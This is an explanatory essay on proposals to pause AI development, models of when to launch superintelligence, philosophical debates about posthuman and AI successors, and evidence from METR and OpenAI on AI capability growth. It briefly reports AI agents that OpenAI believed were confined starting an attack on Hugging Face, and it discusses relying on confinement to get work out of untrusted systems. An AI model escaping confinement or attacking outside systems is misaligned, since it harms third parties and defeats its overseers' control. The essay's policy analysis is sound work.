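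| AI Futures Project's Plan A | When alarming AI systems persuade the United States to seek a deal | Superintelligence delayed by about ten years | Joint inspection, backed by a threat to destroy data centres |

A company can also slow down by itself, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. This gives it time to repair a fault it has already found, but gives courts and legislatures hardly any extra time unless the other developers wait too.

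### How Plan A would work

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who contributed writing to the plan but speaks only for himself, describes the scheme in detail. In the scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't control AI while racing China, so it proposes a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it.

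Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Inspectors in chip factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed customers. Investigators would use sales records to trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

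In the early 2030s, the two countries would raise the permitted level of AI ability together. Developers would have to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Heavily guarded copies of these systems would work on alignment. If they succeeded, in about 2040 governments would give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

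This would be slow only compared with what the project expects otherwise. The scenario includes a cure for cancer in 2035 and economies that more than double in a year. Much of the medical benefit could arrive before superintelligence, which partly answers Bostrom's worry about deaths during a delay. But the plan requires people to get useful research out of systems they can't yet fully trust. It relies on confining those systems to make this safe, and the attack on Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI believed it had confined.

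The plan's supporters do not ask for 50 years, partly because agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. If an AI treaty had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only 21 per cent of lasting 30. The project also thinks that inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university laboratory could train an AI system that now requires a city-sized data centre.

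MIRI would accept a much longer halt because it is less confident that anyone can solve alignment in ten years. If alignment took 30 years, Plan A would reach its deadline with the main problem unsolved. *Introducing Plan A* would let trustworthy AI postpone superintelligence until 2100 if necessary, but governments would need an aligned AI before they could safely let it make that decision.

### Does more time lower the total risk?

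*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises several models that bear on whether delay would make humanity as a whole safer.

The simplest is by Binder (2021). Let *λ* be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, and let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence at time *t* destroys it. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)·(1 − *p*)

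Waiting another year raises this as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, grows by a larger percentage than *λ*. If *p* falls at a steady rate *s*, the best time to launch is when

*p* = *λ*/(*λ* + *s*)

Bostrom's formula for an individual gives the same result when life after the launch is endless, except that it uses a person's death rate instead of humanity's. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, and other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity should then wait 39 years, until the AI risk is about 1 per cent. That wait cuts the total risk, including the other dangers, from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. Bostrom's average person, facing the same AI risk, would wait nine and a half years and launch when it is 19 per cent.

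If the other dangers came to 1 per cent a year, the best time to launch would be after 17 years, when the AI risk was 9 per cent. A government that put the risk of its own destruction at 1 per cent a year might launch then, even though the rest of humanity would do better to wait. Safety research that lowered the AI risk from 20 per cent to 8 could therefore backfire by persuading such a government to launch at once instead of waiting.

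Binder's model assumes that safety improves over time, which opponents of a pause doubt. If researchers could learn little without more advanced systems to study, *s* would be close to zero during a halt. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting helps only if *s* is greater than *λ*. Even slow progress on safety would meet that condition when other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year, but the progress would have to continue for decades to justify a wait of decades.

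Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), who studied economic growth in general, suggests that the world may be passing through a "time of perils", when people can already build technologies that might destroy civilisation but are still too poor to pay for much safety. As people grow richer, they care more about staying alive and less about buying more things, so they devote more of their income to safety. Faster growth can therefore increase the chance of long-run survival by getting the world through this period sooner, even if it raises the danger for a while.

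For example, suppose the danger lasts until incomes have quadrupled, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. At 2 per cent growth, this takes 70 years and the total risk is 30 per cent. At 4 per cent growth, it takes 35 years and the total risk is 16 per cent. But if faster growth also raised the yearly risk to 1.2 per cent, the total would be about 35 per cent, and slower growth would be safer.

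The economist Charles Jones starts from the same observation about wealth and safety but reaches a different conclusion. In a 2016 paper, he argued that rich societies may do best to restrain growth or steer invention towards saving lives. In his 2024 model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner has to decide when to switch it off.

Suppose, as a simplification, that AI raises everyone's spending by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to spending in every later year. The added risk of death is equivalent to losing 1 per cent of six times that spending, or 6 per cent, so the planner should continue. As people get richer, however, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of what they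 spend. The planner should stop when the multiple reaches ten, because the loss then equals the gain.

If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, that happens after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it happens in less than five years, with a risk of about 4 per cent. Economists can't settle which assumption is right for incomes nobody has ever had. Jones also found that a planner would tolerate much more risk if AI saved lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra spending does.

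The two economists disagree about growth because they assume different sources of danger. Aschenbrenner assumes it comes from spending years at a dangerous level of technology, which growth moves the world past. For Jones, the danger comes from the AI that produces the growth, so running that AI for longer always adds risk. Jones's model fits a world that keeps using dangerous AI to get richer, while Aschenbrenner's fits better if the money goes into protection that works. People who want to slow AI can accept that growth makes societies safer and still object to growth that comes from systems they can't control.

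### Stockpiled computing power

A pause may make later progress faster. If developers stop training more capable models but factories continue to make chips, developers will have many more chips to use when the pause ends, which is called a hardware overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to pausing to the AI Futures Project's figures. Plan A holds back software from about 2030, but the world's stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the added computing power would therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

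Unused software would accumulate too. Companies could keep researching algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the rules could then adopt all the banned algorithms at once.

Plan A proposes making cheating self-defeating. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and almost all Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted permission from the other side. If either country broke the deal, the other would cut off permission and destroy the violator's data centres.

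Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Detecting the breach might take days, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating country might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its buildings. Above all, the other side might not carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and starting a round of destruction in which it would lose its own data centres too. The destruction would have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Governments could let AI systems order the strike without human approval, but then they would have to trust those systems with that decision.

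The more dangerous AI would be without a deal, the more reasonable it is to accept a deal that might collapse. Suppose a deal would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent if it held and raise it to 50 per cent if it collapsed. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10 per cent should want at least an 83 per cent chance that the deal will hold, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent should accept a chance as low as 21 per cent.

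A treaty that stopped AI chip production would avoid most of the overhang. Forethought leans towards a milder version, in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more chips later, but few would agree to destroy expensive ones they already had. One drawback is that smaller models might need to reason in ways people can't follow to match the ability of large models, which can reason in readable words. Improved software would also reach secret projects more easily than chips would.

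MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest almost the opposite remedy, which is for developers to find better algorithms now. Fewer would then remain to be found later, so the intelligence explosion might start sooner but be less abrupt. This would help only if early progress used up the easy improvements, and it would leave less time to prepare. They also suggest that the leading country build a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment, though its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it from gaining that lead.

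### Rivals who don't stop

If only careful developers pause, reckless ones could take the lead. This is a strong objection to one company pausing for long, but a weaker one to an agreement that covers almost all of the world's chips.

In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Kokotajlo proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join. He argues that slowing American research would slow Chinese research too. That seems right where Chinese companies learn from American models, but the effect would weaken as they caught up.

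Plan A would help China catch up. Forethought points out that China would get access to published algorithms and a much larger share of computing power, so it would be in a better position to win if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres. Forethought fears this could end in a single global dictatorship, but still thinks the plan would reduce the danger of AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance.

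### The powers needed to enforce a pause

Whoever enforces a pause decides who may use the most valuable technology in the world. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in great detail how to monitor computers and threaten to destroy them, but has almost no procedures for making decisions. Two governments that can monitor every chip still need a way to decide when to raise the limit on AI ability and what to do when they disagree. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks an American government alarmed enough to make such a deal would simply take over the AI companies.

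MIRI concedes that its proposed agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but believes it would create fewer than the present course does. This argument has some merit, since a race could also leave a few companies or officials with unmatched power. Enforcement can be fairly narrow while dangerous AI needs huge data centres, because inspectors can visit those without searching anyone's home. It would become much more intrusive once a few scattered computers were enough, which gives the AI Futures Project another reason to want a deadline.

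If AI progress slowed by itself, the controls would prove unnecessary, but the officials running them might not want to give them up. Governments could limit this danger by tying emergency powers to a clear sign, agreed in advance, that an intelligence explosion has begun, and letting the powers lapse if the sign never appeared. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest announcing a sign of this kind, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

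### Pausing at the wrong time

Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggest how bad timing could produce the kind of harmful pause he warns against. A pause before AGI existed would miss the burst of safety progress he expects once it arrives, and political support for waiting might run out before then. A pause that continued after the easy safety gains were over would lead to deaths and achieve little.

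The wait might also be more dangerous than ordinary life. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, build drone swarms or spread confusion, and governments might go to war over who would control the next system. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed sharply at that point, they would be more likely to rise than fall, because new medicines need trials before they can save many lives. Doubling the death rate in his model shortens the best pause only slightly.

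Supporters of Plan A would answer that its pause comes late, when researchers already have very capable systems to study, and that joint monitoring would make those systems harder to misuse. Supporters of an immediate ban reply that nobody knows which system will be the first that people can't stop, so anyone who holds off until the most informative moment to pause may wait too long.

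## Whether a posthuman future is worth wanting

The arguments about speed and order mostly concern what could go wrong, but other writers ask whether a posthuman future would be good even if the technology worked as intended. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, sets aside practical objections, such as cost, danger and harm to society, and considers two objections that would apply even to a safe, cheap technology: posthuman lives might be worse than human ones, or they might be good for the beings who live them but not for us.

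Some writers would therefore keep people roughly as they are. Others want people to become posthuman, and a few would let artificial successors take our place.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries most about equality. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, criticises the movement of that name, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. His main argument has three premises:

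1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Radical enhancement would change that essence.
3. Beings who don't share an essence have no agreed basis for equal rights.

Francis Fukuyama concludes that enhancement threatens equality. Enhanced people might claim extra rights, and everyone else might feel forced to become enhanced too. In his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*, he called the human essence "Factor X". According to *All Too Human*, an *In These Times* review of the book, he expects enhanced people to see themselves as natural aristocrats.

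The human essence is difficult to define. A newborn baby and a Nobel prizewinner both have it, so it can't depend on being clever, and it's hard to see why becoming much cleverer would destroy it.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have more of than others. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have both. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no sign that one group has to lose status for another to gain it.

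That history is less reassuring than Bostrom suggests. In each case a powerful group admitted a weaker one, often because the weaker group could strike, vote or fight. After a transition, unenhanced humans would be the weaker group, and posthumans might not need them for anything.

Bostrom also points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. He expects a continuum of differently enhanced people, not two hostile species. This is a good answer for modest enhancement, where the groups would overlap, but a poor one for a being that could take over the planet alone. Bostrom treats that case separately and says anyone who wanted to create such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

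Fukuyama also argues that our good traits depend on our bad ones. He says that without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Someone who removed one trait would therefore change others without knowing which. The examples are debatable, but if he is right, people should make small changes and wait to see the results, which a fast transition would leave little time to do.

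### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about people whose parents chose their genes. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of his book on the subject, describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A free and equal person must be able to see herself as the author of her own life.
2. Someone whose parents selected her abilities will see herself as partly their project.
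3. She will therefore share the authorship of her life with them, though they don't share theirs with her.

Habermas concludes that the state should prevent genetic enhancement, though he would allow parents to use genetic intervention to prevent serious disease. Parents also shape children by bringing them up, but he thinks a grown child can question her upbringing in a way she can't question her genes.

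Sandel and Bostrom disagree about enhancement, but both reject this argument. A child whose parents didn't design her doesn't choose her genes either, because she gets them by lottery. Bostrom adds that good health and a wide range of talents usually give a person more choices. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* reports that Habermas accepts his argument would fail if a change increased the child's choices. The argument also doesn't apply to adults who alter their own genes.

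The claim about how such children would see themselves is partly a prediction. Bostrom recalls that in the 1970s people wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by IVF. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) reviews the many criticisms and still finds the argument from autonomy promising.

Habermas's concern applies more strongly to artificial minds than to children. Parents who select an embryo influence a child's abilities, but the designers of an AI may also choose the values it would use to judge what they did.

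### Sandel on giftedness

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks the usual objections to enhancement overlook the main issue. In *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004), he rejects the complaint that genetically enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. He also asks whether anything would still be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and open to everybody.

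Sandel argues that important virtues depend on accepting that our talents, and our children's, are not wholly our own doing, and that enhancement expresses and encourages a "drive to mastery" which makes this harder to accept. Parents who choose a child's traits would lose some of what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel thinks the relationship between parent and child would be worse even if the child came to no harm.

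This way of thinking is partly religious, but Commonweal notes that Sandel doesn't require anyone to believe in a giver. Calling a talent a gift may only mean that it is beyond our control.

Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) treats solidarity as the most important of the values Sandel wants to protect. People who see their success as partly luck have a reason to help the less lucky. If parents could choose their children's talents, others might start to blame them for a child's disability. Crooked Timber gives the example of Down's syndrome. In most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with the condition is now usually a choice, even if only the choice to refuse a test.

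Sandel's strongest point is the one about solidarity, because it would matter to people who don't share his view of parenthood. But it is an objection to what enhancement might do to our attitudes, and Bostrom can fairly reply that wanting to be posthuman might reveal a character flaw even if being posthuman turned out to be very good.

Sandel also accepts medicine, because he thinks it lets natural abilities flourish. He admits that some cases fall between healing and enhancement, such as a drug that restores the memory people normally lose with age. If treatments for ageing itself count as healing, his argument permits much of what supporters of a fast transition hope for.

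### Agar on what we would leave behind

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End* he rejects only radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond anything now possible. His argument can be put like this:

1. Much of what we value, such as our friendships, sports and art, is valuable to beings with roughly human abilities.
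2. A radically enhanced person would stop caring about many of these things, or could no longer take part in them properly.
3. When we decide what to become, we have good reason to protect what we value now.

It follows that radical enhancement would usually be bad for us. For example, a mother who became vastly more intelligent than her children might find them as hard to talk to as adults find babies. She might be content afterwards, but by Agar's argument the change would still be a loss, because she now wants to keep enjoying their company.

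Bostrom's best answer is that we have all gone through a similar change by growing up. An adult's mind is far more capable than an infant's, and adults have lost interest in most of what delighted them at the age of two, but nobody thinks it would have been better to stay two. He says that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would pity anyone who failed to.

Bostrom's comparison with a child growing up is weaker than it seems, because a child grows into a kind of life that her parents already lead and can recommend, while nobody can yet recommend a posthuman life from experience. A small child also has few commitments to break, whereas Bostrom accepts that an adult may have some that rule out becoming posthuman. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife and would never act against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he stay human. Bostrom thinks such cases are rare,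 but the conflict would be common if only some people could afford enhancement, or if some changed much faster than their families.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being whose health, thinking or emotional life far exceeds what any present human could achieve without new technology. Someone who stayed healthy for 300 years would qualify even with ordinary intelligence. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way.

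He first argues that people already value these abilities. They pay for medicine and safer cars, and employers have to pay more for dangerous work. He suspects that people who say they don't want very long lives are imagining years of illness. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent of people wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent later said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. Because the answers changed so much with the wording, the survey is weak evidence for either side.

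Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. The tribe would be right to expect that so much land contains valuable things they lack. Similarly, there are far more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if all the best lives were human.

The range of possible lives is larger for posthumans than for us. This is a good reason to think that some posthuman lives would be better than ours, but it doesn't show that we would find them. The larger range also includes worse lives, and a mind that could feel greater joy might also be able to feel greater pain.

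Even if such a life were excellent, a person might not survive the change. Bostrom gives seven conditions that would make survival most plausible:

- the change adds abilities without taking any away,
- it happens gradually over a long period,
- the person freely and competently chooses each step,
- she can still use her old abilities from time to time,
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires,
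- she keeps many of her relationships, and
- the change fits her own account of her life.

Bostrom doesn't think all seven conditions are necessary. Growing up fails several of them, since nobody chooses it or remembers being a newborn. Still, a transition that took a year or two would make it hard to change gradually, consider each step and keep old friends. If a person's mind ran at five times the normal speed, she could fit ten years of change into two, but her unenhanced friends would have only two years to get used to it. Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman is therefore strongest when people can set their own pace.

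### Purpose in a solved world

People with greater abilities might find everything too easy. Bostrom answered in 2008 that they could take on harder challenges and need not lose their taste for simple things. Someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg, for example, can still enjoy a folk song.

That answer assumes that challenges remain. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world", in which technology can do everything better than people can. He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the shallower one, nobody needs a job, but people still have to exercise to stay fit and practise to learn the piano. In the deeper one, a pill keeps them fit and a device gives them the skill overnight, so even their hobbies achieve nothing they couldn't get without effort.

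Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. They could be full of pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand, but she has chosen a goal that requires using a club. Other purposes would come from people's ties to one another. For example, a friend might want you to sing at her wedding, rather than a machine with a better voice.

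People who believe a good life must make a real difference to the world will find this disappointing. But much work now makes a difference because somebody is suffering. A surgeon's work matters because people fall ill, and hardly anyone would keep people ill to give surgeons a purpose.

Which technology comes first affects how soon this problem arises. If biological enhancement came first, cleverer people might spend decades on problems that nobody else could solve. But a superintelligence that arrived first might solve those problems before anyone became posthuman.

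### Accepting successors

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. He thought of them as descendants who would inherit our culture instead of our genes, and he later wrote that people should give them every advantage and then bow out.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk and later interviews that AI will inevitably succeed humans. He says no government can stop research everywhere, so people will eventually understand intelligence and build machines more intelligent than themselves. He also argues that the most intelligent beings will gain the most power over time. He thinks people should prepare for this succession and not resist it.

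Even if Sutton's prediction is right, it doesn't follow that the result would be good. Ageing has been inevitable throughout history, and few people see that as a reason not to cure it.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article, gives a moral argument instead. It has three main premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
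2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational desires and bodily decay, so these minds could live much better lives than we do.
3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

The Earth's resources are limited, and Shiller expects artificial beings to use them more efficiently than humans do. He concludes that the good and decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave the planet to them.

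Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a more popular one. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain, even though a different policy would also change who is born. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small benefit, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice.

Shiller answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give life depth by arguing that designers could include whatever imperfections were good for their creations, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. He doubts that improving humans would work as well as creating new beings, because our bodies are hard to repair and need a great deal of farmland. If diversity matters, he suggests keeping a few small human communities.

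### Who would be wronged

Shiller has in mind a gradual decline in which each generation has fewer children, and he rules out force and suicide. If every couple had one child and a generation lasted 30 years, the population would take about 390 years to fall to a million and almost 1,000 years to disappear. Accepting his argument therefore doesn't require a fast transition.

Nobody would die early under such a plan, but people who want grandchildren, or want their language and religion to continue, would lose something important to them. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with prejudice in favour of our own race. The comparison is unfair to many of these people, because a father may care more about his own daughter than about a happier stranger without believing she has more rights.

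In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could help to provide this. If he is right, people might feel less of a loss at being succeeded by such beings. But his argument supports creating artificial offspring, who could live alongside ordinary children rather than replace them.

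Consent is a greater obstacle to Shiller's plan, because he doesn't want to override the wishes of people now alive and would let anyone have natural children. Suppose 99 per cent of people agreed to the plan and halved their numbers each generation, while the other 1 per cent grew by 20 per cent each generation. The descendants of those who refused would be the majority within six generations, and humanity would then start growing again. Voluntary replacement would lead to extinction only if practically everyone agreed to it in every generation.

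A sudden replacement by AI would be different. A company or government might start it without asking anyone, and people who objected could not protect themselves by having children. Greater intelligence alone would not make the machines worthy successors, since Yudkowsky's imagined machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces would also be more intelligent than we are. Shiller's argument works only if the designers can reliably choose what their creations are like, so anyone who accepts it needs a solution to the alignment problem as much as people who want humanity to survive do.

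### Would an upload be you?

Uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, might let people become the successors themselves. In a 2010 paper, partly reprinted as *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original.

He contrasts two main methods. Destructive uploading is the usual kind of whole brain emulation, in which scanning destroys the original brain. In gradual uploading, a tiny device learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it. The process repeats until the whole brain is artificial.

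Destructive uploading might be a form of death. Suppose a machine uploads Dave without damaging his brain, which leaves two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, which suggests that DigiDave is only a copy. And if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it would be strange for killing BioDave to turn DigiDave into Dave.

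Gradual uploading suggests the opposite. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he notices no difference. It's hard to pick a month in which he dies. If he survives that, he should also survive the same process over a few hours, and then over a few minutes. If the process is sped up further, the whole brain is eventually replaced at once, which is destructive uploading.

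The two arguments can't both be right. Someone who thinks people survive uploading can borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit's discussion of people whose brains are divided between two bodies, and say that perhaps Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even though neither is strictly identical to him. Someone who thinks uploading is death can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship seems to remain the same ship if sailors replace its planks one at a time, but a copy built from scratch doesn't seem to be the same ship.

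Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed her body and built an exact copy from new matter. Another 31 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that she would die.

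In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker suggests a compromise. He thinks uploading would preserve the type of person but not the particular individual, much as a new copy of a burned book preserves its text, and that it might still be worthwhile. Preserving the type would console someone who wanted her character and projects to continue, but not someone who mainly wanted to avoid dying.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that emulation will save people now alive. Present scanning methods are destructive, and nobody has built the neuron-sized devices that gradual uploading would need. Destructive scanning is therefore more feasible than gradual uploading, but people also have more reason to fear it. Eth's safety argument for emulation doesn't have this problem, because a copy could have its donor's values whether or not it was the same person.

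Agar argues that this uncertainty makes uploading a bad bet. He expects that by the time people can upload, medicine will also offer them much longer and healthier lives, so they will have a lot to lose. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a person survives destructive uploading. A patient with a year to live might sensibly take that chance. But if medicine could give her another 1,000 years, uploading would have to give her almost 1,700 if she survived it to match that on average.

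### Would anybody be there to benefit?

Being conscious means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. If a machine has none, then on most views nothing can go well or badly for it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a possible society with astonishing technology and nobody to enjoy it, which he called a "Disneyland without children".

Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. Chalmers thinks functionalism is closer to the truth. He says we don't know how silicon could produce experience, but we don't know how neurons do it either.

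Chalmers supports this by returning to gradual uploading. Each artificial part does exactly what the neuron it replaces did, so the person behaves as before. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take the person from a full inner life to none. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white but sincerely insist that the colours were as bright as ever. He finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

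People who think consciousness is biological can answer that the person's behaviour doesn't prove they are conscious, because the replacement parts guarantee the same behaviour either way. There is no "consciousness meter" to settle the matter. Chalmers's argument also applies only to systems that work like a particular brain in enough detail, so it gives some reason to think an accurate emulation would be conscious, but not that an AI with a different design would be. An AI trained on human writing might describe feelings convincingly without having any, because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs.

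The answer matters much more for some futures than for others.

| Future | If machines can be conscious | If only living brains can be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Biologically enhanced people | Human welfare | Human welfare |
| People living alongside AI | Human welfare, and perhaps machine welfare | Human welfare only |
| Everyone uploads | Welfare, though perhaps not that of the original people | None |
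| AI replaces everyone | Welfare, if the machines have the right design | None |

Conscious machines might not be happy. If a company ran a million copies of a mind that hated its work, the result could be worse than an empty world. People could mistakenly give up their place to machines that have no feelings, or mistreat machines that feel a great deal.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that artificial successors would be conscious, and that their world would then contain five times as much welfare as ours. Replacing humanity would quadruple expected welfare, but there would be a one-in-five chance of ending all human welfare and putting nothing in its place. People could instead build AI and live alongside it while they tried to find out whether it was conscious. If Shiller's utopia would last a million years, spending a century on the question would take up only 0.01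 per cent of that time.

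## Evidence on speed, on the leading route and on the odds of a good outcome

People can spend a century finding out whether machines are conscious only if nobody builds a superintelligence in the meantime. Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have measured how quickly AI is improving and how much it contributes to its own improvement, but they disagree about what the results mean.

### How long a task AI can finish

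The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI agents the same tasks. For each agent, it then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For o3, a leading model at the time, it was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

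Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because a test can place a model accurately only if it includes tasks too hard for that model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its latest-results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

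METR compares its tasks to work that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace a professional for 12 hours. Computers can score the results automatically, and agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks don't involve other people, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. His conclusion that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers goes too far, because models have improved enormously on the same kind of test, even if the number of hours shouldn't be taken literally.

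Extrapolating the trend is riskier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To get from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, the time horizon would have to double between seven and eight times. If every doubling were equally hard, that would take about two and a half years at one doubling every four months, the rate in some recent accounts, or more than four years at one every seven months.

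In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but choosing a good research direction isn't that kind of problem.

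### How much AI helps to build AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at real internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rises from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rises from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI reported all these figures itself.

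These results support both sides. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. But the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR's tests had stopped giving reliable results for the best models at 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than a benchmark. He finds that from June to October the length of task OpenAI's agents could do with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but Naam is right that tests of real work are better evidence than benchmarks of how well agents can do it.

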